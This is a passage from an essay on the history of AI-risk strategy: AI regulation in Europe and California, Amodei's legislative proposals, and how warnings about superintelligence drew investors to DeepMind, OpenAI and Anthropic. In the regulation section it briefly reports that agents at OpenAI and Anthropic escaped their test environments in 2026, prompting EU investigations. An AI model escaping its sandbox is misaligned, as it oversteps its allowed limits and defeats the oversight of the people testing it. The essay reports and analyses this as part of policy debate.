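The European law shows how an early rule can miss the danger. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be put to almost any use and are the main subject of the argument about AI risk. This was a serious gap, but the process was slow enough that legislators had time to fix it during the negotiations. The rules they added presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic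 operations, and they let the Commission change that figure later.

They may have left another gap, in how the Act treats research. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first serious test of these powers may be the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment and a similar escape at Anthropic. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that an exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage that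 Yudkowsky and others expected to be most dangerous, when a model is still inside the laboratory and not yet part of a product on sale.

Alarm about AI reached California's legislature, as the strategists had predicted, but Governor Newsom shared their worry about premature regulation and vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state seek penalties if a developer's violation led to harm. In his veto message, Newsom said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he described AI as a technology still in its infancy. He argued that a law about only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, the first of the harms the strategists had feared, because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

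A year later he signed the milder SB 53. Its main requirement, that companies publish a safety framework, is close to the first of Yudkowsky's two suggestions from 2008, and the penalties in SB 1047 resembled the second. So the early strategists could have asked legislators for something even though nobody knew how to build a safe AI. Legislators don't need to know what a safe model looks like to require a company to explain how it checks for safety.

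Experience with privacy law suggests such rules can work. AI100 cites a study that compared the United States with four European countries. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany had vaguer goals but tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement, and companies there took more responsibility for privacy. SB 53 requires transparency, but its enforcement looks weak. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of those companies, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

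Rules have also been easier to undo than the strategists feared, at least in the United States. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions each year. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI that would need correcting. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission has used its existing consumer protection powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both. A European law is much harder to repeal than a president's order, so the fear of permanent mistakes may still prove justified in Europe.

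### Partisan capture

The participant in the 2013 LessWrong discussion who compared mercury with carbon dioxide feared that publicity would turn AI into a partisan subject, on which Congress could do nothing. AI was not yet partisan in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. By the end of 2026 it was beginning to look that way. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that American legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have followed Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democratic leaders have joined those calls, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January. This is roughly the division the participant feared, but publicity may not have caused it, since the two parties disagree about regulating business in general. The Democrats' victory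 may also make a law more likely, though Trump could veto it.

### Who writes the rules

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest, of the measures in the table, to the hasty law that the strategists feared. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. That is a serious drafting problem if the aim is to ban only superintelligence, but less serious if the aim is delay. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

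That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered an alternative in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation with five main elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

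Most of these proposals would help people find out whether a model is dangerous without requiring legislators to know in advance. The exception is the power to block training, because an official would have to decide which training is too risky. The waiting period is closest to what Grace had in mind. It requires little understanding of AI, and it would bind every leading American laboratory, so it would avoid some of the problems of slowing only one developer.

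Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics on the left had raised a similar worry in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and adds that Amodei's company is winning it. Stanton reports that Amodei himself warned in the November essay against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

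The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, so they could protect the leaders from new competitors. But the waiting period applies first to whoever has the strongest model and gives the others two or three months to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have left it out.

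An early critic of SIAI raised a concern similar to capture, which was not among the harms that Karnofsky or Freitas-Groff's correspondents described. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in his *SIAI critique* that the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* did not define its terms rigorously, which would let wealthy organisations building AI define them to suit their own interests. Hibbard was worried about vague standards, whereas the strategists mostly feared standards that were precise and wrong. The same law can have both problems. SB 53, for example, lets each company write its own safety framework.

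### Too late or still too early?

Those who think regulation came too late can point first to how long it takes. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July 2026, a few weeks before that power began. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT to show what general-purpose models could do, and had then taken as long, enforcement would have started in early 2028. Anyone who wants a law in force when dangerous AI arrives has to start while the danger still looks remote, and so has to accept being called premature.

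Two of the early reasons for avoiding politics are also in tension. Yudkowsky said that a political movement needs decades to succeed, while the people who answered Freitas-Groff said that it was too soon to begin. If a movement takes decades, its members should either start long before they know exactly what to ask for or conclude that politics will never be fast enough. Yudkowsky took more or less the second view in 2008. Waiting makes sense only to someone who thinks politics can move quickly once the time comes.

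The main argument that regulation is still premature is that nobody can yet say how to guarantee that a much more capable AI will be safe, so a detailed technical standard could easily be the wrong one. Some early writers warned that if some countries enforced a ban and others secretly ignored it, research might move to the countries that cared least about safety. Delay could also increase the danger, because chips and methods may keep improving while developers hold back, and the first developer to start again could then make a larger and more sudden advance.

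These arguments are good against some laws but weak against requirements to test models, publish safety plans and report accidents, which would help reduce the ignorance. The case that rules of this kind came too late is stronger. The strategists tended to treat all regulation alike, and the dangers of a bad ban made them wary of asking even for mandatory accident reporting.

The strategists' caution also did not keep legislators away from the subject. The European Commission proposed the AI Act while most of the field was still avoiding politics.

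## Fear that warnings would draw investors and states to AGI

The strategists feared that warnings would speed up AI development, as well as prompt hasty laws to restrain it. Someone who warns that a machine could take over the world implies that people can probably build such a machine and that it would be enormously powerful. Listeners who believe this and think they could handle the danger have a reason to start building.

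Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the problem its usual name, an attention hazard, which is the risk created by drawing notice to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom distinguishes this from an idea hazard, in which the idea itself is new, as the idea of a fission bomb once was. Attention to a known idea can still do damage because it helps an adversary find the effective methods among countless ways to cause harm. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses are a better weapon than explosives. Bostrom had a draft of the paper by 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

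The idea of superhuman machines was already public, but the strategists could still persuade someone that such machines were worth funding. That makes AGI a good candidate for what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But the adversary he describes wants to do harm, whereas most of the people who started AI companies after hearing the warnings said they wanted to prevent harm.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will guess that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He acknowledged that even thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, since people who have a good idea want to share it. His only answer was that "one likes to believe" such work helps on balance.

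The harm that attention can do depends on the audience. A single investor with a few million dollars can start a company. A government can spend thousands of times as much, but usually only after many officials have agreed. Members of the public can buy products, vote and apply for jobs, but it takes many of them to change the pace of research.

### Stealth and a "nightmare scenario"

In 2011 a LessWrong user with a background in psychology asked, in *Self-improving AGI*, whether people who hoped to build a safe AGI should confront the public with what it could do or keep a low profile. The user thought talking about AGI did no harm for the time being, because outsiders took it for science fiction, but expected robots and simpler AI to make it believable in a decade or so. People might then try to stop it. The user preferred public apathy to hostility, and recommended a "semi-stealthy" international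 project, organised like the CERN physics laboratory, that would pretend to be building a roughly human-level AI.

This early case for secrecy rests on the author's expectation that publicity would provoke opposition, from voters who would never consent and from governments that would not tolerate an American AGI. It has little to do with an attention hazard, since the author hardly considered that anyone might copy the idea. Readers objected that a secret project has fewer people checking its code, and that separate secret teams could not warn each other about dangerous designs. One added that a project that lies about its aims loses everyone's trust if somebody finds out. The same reader remarked that the author, having published the essay, would now be a liability to any such project.

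In 2018, MIRI began keeping its research private by default because it worried about speeding up AI. In 2023, a MIRI employee said in a forum discussion that, by colleagues' accounts, the prevailing view there had long been that talk of how powerful AI could get would only excite people and make them go faster. A commenter in the same discussion had accepted that view and declined to help with a popular book on AI safety. The commenter had considered a world in which 10% of people knew about superintelligence a "nightmare scenario" because it might speed up development.

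It isn't obvious how ordinary people's knowledge would turn into faster research. The best documented cases of acceleration all involve people with money.

### DeepMind's first investor

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, spoke at SIAI's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference, and Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* calls the lecture an alibi. His opening slide carried the first public mention of DeepMind, the company he officially founded that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

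According to Business Insider, Hassabis got a brief chance to speak with Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, Hassabis told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both pieces have the same value. Thiel met him and his co-founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. According to Hodson, this was £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised.

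Alton, in *The end is nigh*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in a February 2023 tweet reprinted by Smoking Robot (2023), writing that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling Yudkowsky, who had attacked him two months earlier. His claim about OpenAI is more reliable than his claim about DeepMind, because OpenAI is his own company.

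Thiel did not need a warning to interest him in AGI. He had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long to come, rather than a robot uprising. Hassabis had been planning a career in AI since he was about 20. The two men needed a place to meet, and the institute that most feared unsafe AGI provided one. Muehlhauser complained that the institute's early appeals selected for people interested in future technology, and the same complaint applies to its conference.

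Thiel's money may have mattered to DeepMind for only a short time. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he considered the company too expensive and too mainstream. If it was mainstream by then, DeepMind could have found other backers within two years or so. But the reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone called AGI mainstream in 2012, and if the reviewer is right, Thiel's money mattered for longer. CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn also invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

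### "Someone other than Google"

Elon Musk is a better example of someone the warnings influenced. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman writes that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments persuaded Musk that there was something to worry about, but that Musk at first thought a colony on Mars might save people. Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory and told him that AI would follow people to Mars.

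Musk, who was alarmed by AI, invested in DeepMind and boasted about the investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Mallaby thinks this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, which Musk had tried to buy himself. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a message that Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

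Altman's argument depends on three premises: AI will come whatever anyone does, it matters greatly who builds it first, and Google is not the best candidate. Much of the support for the second premise had come from the warnings, but they did not imply the first. Someone who rejected the first premise could have responded to the same warnings by asking Google to slow down.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would start with seven to ten people and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Altman also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk answered, "Agree on all".

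These dates show that Musk had agreed to Altman's plan before his 44th birthday party in July 2015, so nothing said there can have started OpenAI. Musk had quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and writers often present a quarrel at a party as OpenAI's origin. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history with the birthday party, which Page attended. An earlier argument with Page may have made Musk more receptive to Altman's plan.

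Mallaby also describes an episode that counts against private persuasion. DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Hassabis hoped to make AI safe by gathering the best researchers in a single team. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans and then backed a competitor, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

The new laboratory was soon in a race. In November 2015 Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and OpenAI quickly raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February Musk told a colleague to offer still more, writing that they would "get whipped by Deepmind"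 unless they hired the best people in the world.

### The half of the warning they acted on

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would be immensely powerful and that nobody knew how to make it safe. OpenAI's founders took the first claim very seriously, but in their emails they worried mostly about who would control AGI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two of Musk's colleagues recalling his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". An AGI that reliably obeyed a dictator would be terrible, but building one would first require solving the problem of how to make AGI reliably obey anyone, which Yudkowsky thought was the problem most likely to kill everyone.

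Musk's remedy was to spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolise it. Scott Alexander attacked this within a week of the launch, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute reposted. He imagined an elite so worried about one country monopolising atomic weapons that it sends bomb-building instructions to every household in the world.

Somebody sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied within the hour. He accurately summarised the essay's objection that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was good for recruitment for the time being.

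Sutskever, at least, understood the warning but expected to have time to act on it later. Explaining the argument more carefully would not have avoided the hazard in his case.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left around the end of 2020, and in 2021 Dario Amodei and other former colleagues founded Anthropic. Amodei had taken part in the argument over MIRI's strategy in 2013. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. Altman's email gave a very similar reason.

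The founders were already working on AGI, so nobody had to draw their attention to it. Instead, the warnings gave them a reason to start another company. This is harder to prevent by staying out of newspapers than any other effect of the warnings, because the founders were part of the safety community.

Anthropic then unintentionally hastened the release of ChatGPT. By Mallaby's account, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, and Anthropic had built something similar to ChatGPT without releasing it. OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to do so, and hurried ChatGPT out. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

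Journalists now often tell this history as an irony. In its summary of the story by Metz and colleagues, Ben's Bites wrote that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it, and Gregory introduces a podcast series with much the same idea in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. This account fits Musk and Amodei well, but not Thiel, who wanted the Singularity to come sooner, or Page, who according to Hodson said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

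### Did one more careful company help?

Hoffman asked this about OpenAI in 2017 and answered no, whatever its research turned out to be. If the work was relevant to superintelligence, it threatened DeepMind's comfortable lead. A company that is far ahead can stop and check its work, but one with a close rival may skip some checks, and when the rival sees this, it hurries too. OpenAI's habit of publishing also helped other companies catch up, including some that might care less about safety.

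Hoffman thought it more likely that the work was not relevant, in which case OpenAI still did harm by drawing money and talent away from groups working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, $30 million, to get Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman noted that this was more than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley safety centre combined. He had asked many people in the field about OpenAI. They often tried to construct a case for it, but none would say they personally thought it had been a good idea.

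Hoffman expected the second case, but events have been closer to the first, since OpenAI's research led to ChatGPT. Whether a newcomer makes things worse depends on how much safer it is than its rival and how much the competition rushes them both. If, to use made-up figures, Google's project had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the newcomer's had a 20% chance, and each were equally likely to finish first, the newcomer would lower the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But if the race added ten points to both figures, the overall risk would be 35%, which is higher than it would be without the newcomer. The newcomer lowers the risk only if the race adds less than five points.

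The founders could easily get this calculation wrong, because they had to judge how careful they would be. If the new company is no safer than Google, its entry does harm if it causes any rush. Anyone who starts a third company on the same reasoning also has to account for how much it rushes the first two.

Yudkowsky's verdict was harsher than Hoffman's. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a new spirit of cooperation among AI developers, and that nothing else its founders did in their lives would matter by comparison. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes his later view that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest and some employees of Anthropic, which broke away from OpenAI, are noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference" and the law should treat them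 all alike.

When LessWrong users discussed the tweet, one said that OpenAI had changed three things. It had created a second leading laboratory to coordinate, led more people to believe that AI research should be open to everyone, and published its findings on how language models improve with size, which encouraged other companies to build large models of their own. The same user allowed that a race may have been inevitable. Another doubted that the developers would have cooperated much in those six years even without OpenAI.

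### The companies' defence

Defenders of the companies make two different arguments. One is that the companies made AI safer than other developers would have. By 2017, DeepMind was testing its algorithms for dangerous behaviour in simple grid-based games, to study how to turn off an AI that became dangerous and how to prevent unintended side effects (Fortune 2017). Hoffman acknowledged that OpenAI employed some of the most careful people in the field, and Anthropic came to employ far more safety researchers than MIRI.

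An OpenAI employee who disclosed a financial interest in the company argued in November 2023 that Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but much better than those of the next most likely alternatives. A forum commenter made a similar point about the whole field. The commenter had expected ten years earlier that AGI would come from finance, or from Google, Microsoft or Facebook. They considered it a clear win that OpenAI and DeepMind led instead.

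But DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, and by September 2016, when OpenAI was nine months old, it was discussing a deal with Microsoft for $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Careful people who needed that much computing could not stay independent of the companies they had hoped to keep out. They may still have influenced those companies from within. Hodson reports that DeepMind made Google sign an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built, though nobody had published the members' names at the time.

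The other argument is that AGI was coming anyway. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. It helps his case that Page had wanted to build AI long before he bought DeepMind, and that Facebook offered more money for the company than Google did. It seems both bidders would have considered AI valuable without hearing from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

The reviewer of Mallaby's book was not convinced by his suggestion that competition with China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies. Most of Mallaby's own evidence concerns Musk and Altman, who started competing for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer also points out that countries on worse terms than the United States and China have made treaties on nuclear weapons.

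Both sides may be partly right. Google's and Facebook's interest makes it likely that somebody would have pursued AGI, but it does not show that anyone would have done so as early, or that three companies would each have believed they had to beat the others. Hodson notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won its famous match a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Some of that progress must be due to better methods and faster chips that anyone could have used.

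### Private persuasion or publicity?

The strategists who avoided the press for fear of exciting people about AGI kept talking to people in private. Much of the damage, if it was damage, came through those conversations, as the order of events shows.

| Date | Event | How the idea travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2010 | Hassabis meets Thiel, DeepMind's main first investor | SIAI's conference and a party |
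| Around 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk that Mars is no refuge, and Musk invests in DeepMind | Private conversation |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Private talks |
| Second half of 2014 | *Superintelligence* becomes a bestseller | Bookshops and the press |
| May and June 2015 | Altman and Musk agree to start a rival laboratory | Private emails |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Colleagues inside the industry |

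DeepMind had investors and Google had bought it before the first burst of publicity about AI risk. Newspapers played no part in that, though the Summit was a public event. Musk was also worried about AI before he said so in public.

OpenAI is a less clear case because it came after the publicity. Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog in February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk, so a public warning had reached him. But the strategists were avoiding mass campaigns, and most of them were delighted with this serious book by an Oxford philosopher.

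The strategists' quiet work did not prevent their warnings from attracting people to AGI, and may have concentrated that risk. They looked for clever, rich and ambitious people who could grasp an unusual argument quickly, and those people were also the most able to act on it by founding a company. A public campaign would have reached some of them too, along with millions of people who could not have built AGI.

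Complete silence might have worked better, since the companies might have lacked some of their early money if nobody had spoken to Thiel, Tallinn and Musk about AI. But the people trying to make AI safe would then have lost much of their own funding. Thiel paid for the institute's conference, Tallinn co-founded CSER, and Musk later paid for safety research.

There is much less evidence that alarming the general public speeds up AI. Yudkowsky began giving interviews in February 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation. He told TIME (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but that people listened instead. The MIRI employee in the 2023 discussion said MIRI changed its policy because AI had captured so much attention and energy that keeping quiet could no longer help.

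### What moved governments

The direct evidence that warnings made governments want AGI is weak. National programmes followed demonstrations of AI much more closely than they followed warnings. AlphaGo won its match in Seoul in March 2016, watched by an audience that Hodson puts at 280 million. Within days, South Korea's government announced about $860 million for AI research. A newer version beat the leading Chinese player in May 2017, and that July China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials must have begun drafting the plan before the May match, so AlphaGo may have raised its priority more than it inspired it. But Bostrom had pointed out that showing something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it, and a televised victory is far more persuasive than a philosopher's argument. By the time of the Seoul match, his own book had been out for well over a year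 and he had spoken at the United Nations, but there was no sign that any government had started an AGI programme in response.

An indirect connection is more plausible. DeepMind found its first large investor, Peter Thiel, through the AI risk community, and it later built AlphaGo, which impressed governments. But the connection depends on the claim that DeepMind would have struggled without Thiel, and by 2016 Google was funding the company.

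Some leaders have talked about AI in terms similar to Bostrom's. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Musk had been saying alarming things about AI for three years by then, but so had many people who only wanted to sell it, and there is no evidence of where Putin got the idea.

The most suggestive case comes from the United States in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long essay arguing that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that nobody yet knew how to control it, and that America had to build it before China did. In November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission shared his aim of beating China but showed little of his fear about control. This sequence fits an attention hazard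 very well, but the commission had plenty of other reasons to think about a race, since ChatGPT was two years old and the US government had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

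## What the publicity of 2014 and 2015 showed

Between May 2014 and July 2015, AI risk went from an obscure worry to a regular subject in the news. This was the first large test of the strategists' fears about publicity, and by the end of 2016 there were about two and a half years of evidence to check them against. Far fewer people were talking about AI then than in 2024, so it is easier to follow who said what and what happened next. By 2024, so many people were warning about AI, selling it or racing to build it that nobody can say whose words reached a government.

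### From a newspaper article to $10 million

On 1 May 2014 the *Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer had just opened in cinemas, and the four warned readers not to dismiss very intelligent machines as science fiction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

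On 2 December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, covered the reaction for the news agency AFP. They opened with HAL, the androids of *I, Robot* and the Terminator, then asked academics whether Hawking was right. An anthropologist in Lausanne was pleased that somebody from the hard sciences had spoken out. An AI expert in Paris called the warning "over the top" and said there was no data behind it, and a professor in Leeds did not expect full AI in his lifetime. The reporters included Stuart Armstrong among those cautioning against alarm, quoting his book on how badly people had predicted AI since 1956. Armstrong worked with Bostrom at FHI, and the book is itself a warning about AI.

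MIRI had decided to leave outreach to others, but its director, Muehlhauser, joined in when the press became interested. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he corrected the usual story about malicious machines and told readers that the argument for AI risk did not assume that human-level AI was coming soon. He added that he and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists tended to.

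Meanwhile the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark led, was organising a meeting that it did not mention to journalists. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), about 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at the start of January 2015, after the institute had spent at least six months planning the event. The planning must therefore have begun by early July 2014, before Musk recommended the book or Hawking spoke to the BBC. The institute, CSER and Jaan Tallinn provided the money and organisational support.

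The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that no media were present and that nobody could pass on what a speaker had said without the speaker's permission, because the organisers wanted candid discussion. The sessions covered jobs, the law, and how and when people might create human-level AI, and one was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

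About a week later the institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI safe and useful. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the agreement among researchers prompted the donation. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said.

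On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million. Musk's donation supplied $6 million and Open Philanthropy the rest, while the institute kept another $4 million of Musk's money for later. The largest award seems to have been the $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre mentioned in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That left the other 36 teams with about $150,000 each on average. Even so, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that a £1 million grant, shared with CSER, would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines.

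### A mild letter and its headlines

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph letter, predicts huge benefits from AI, possibly including the end of disease and poverty. It recommends research on avoiding "potential pitfalls" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", although a longer document that came with it has a section on superintelligence.

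Almost anyone could sign the letter, and the signers disagreed about a great deal. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, but also Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the three founders of DeepMind, and Bill Hibbard, who had once attacked SIAI's proposals. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), Tegmark wrote that he was most interested in what people do about AI, rather than what they think about it. The letter put that attitude into practice, because people who disagreed about whether AI might kill everyone could still agree that somebody should study how to make it reliable. One early signer wrote in The Conversation that the research would also cover how to spread prosperity to people whom AI had put out of work.

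Popular Science complained that news outlets had turned the letter into a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in AI research, citing CNET and BBC News as examples. Neither had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter. They used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers, instead. Selman told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm this kind of coverage down. He said the popular press went for "this really extreme angle", but an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence, because the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

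The magazine's own account was wrong in the opposite direction. Its writer concluded that the institute wanted AI researchers to look into runaway AI, but without particular urgency. Musk then announced his $10 million and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation never recovers, and the writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headline writers had misread the letter, but they were closer than he was to what some of the people behind it believed. Journalists had to guess what the signers thought because the letter committed them to so little.

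Keeping reporters out of the San Juan conference probably made their guesses about the researchers' views less accurate. The researchers could speak freely, but no journalist heard Selman and Bostrom disagree in the same session. Reporters on short deadlines had to rely on a bland letter and several alarming quotations from famous men.

The headlines about the donation were wilder than those about the letter. Fair examples are the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) and Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*. When the grants came out in July, the Oxford Martin School, to which FHI belonged, reported them on its own website under the headline about saving the world from "evil AI".

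Other outlets were sober. CIO Australia ran the calm headline *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) stayed close to the institute's description of the money. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* put the physicist first but kept to the letter's vocabulary. These headlines turned up in a search, so they can't show what share of coverage was sober. In *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Jones (2015) examined coverage more systematically in four newspapers from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that recent reporting had shifted from the AI already in use to machines that might one day exceed human intelligence.

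*Terminator Genisys* opened in the week of the grants, and the institute's press release also referred to the film, quoting Tegmark as saying that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues". At least one journalist made the same distinction. Fortune (2015) reported that the disasters Musk and others had in mind were not the usual Hollywood kind with terminators.

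### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and another signer of the letter, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He based this on his own survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes. That March the AAAI, the main American society for AI researchers, had sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who have a long record of important work in the field. Its one question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

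| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

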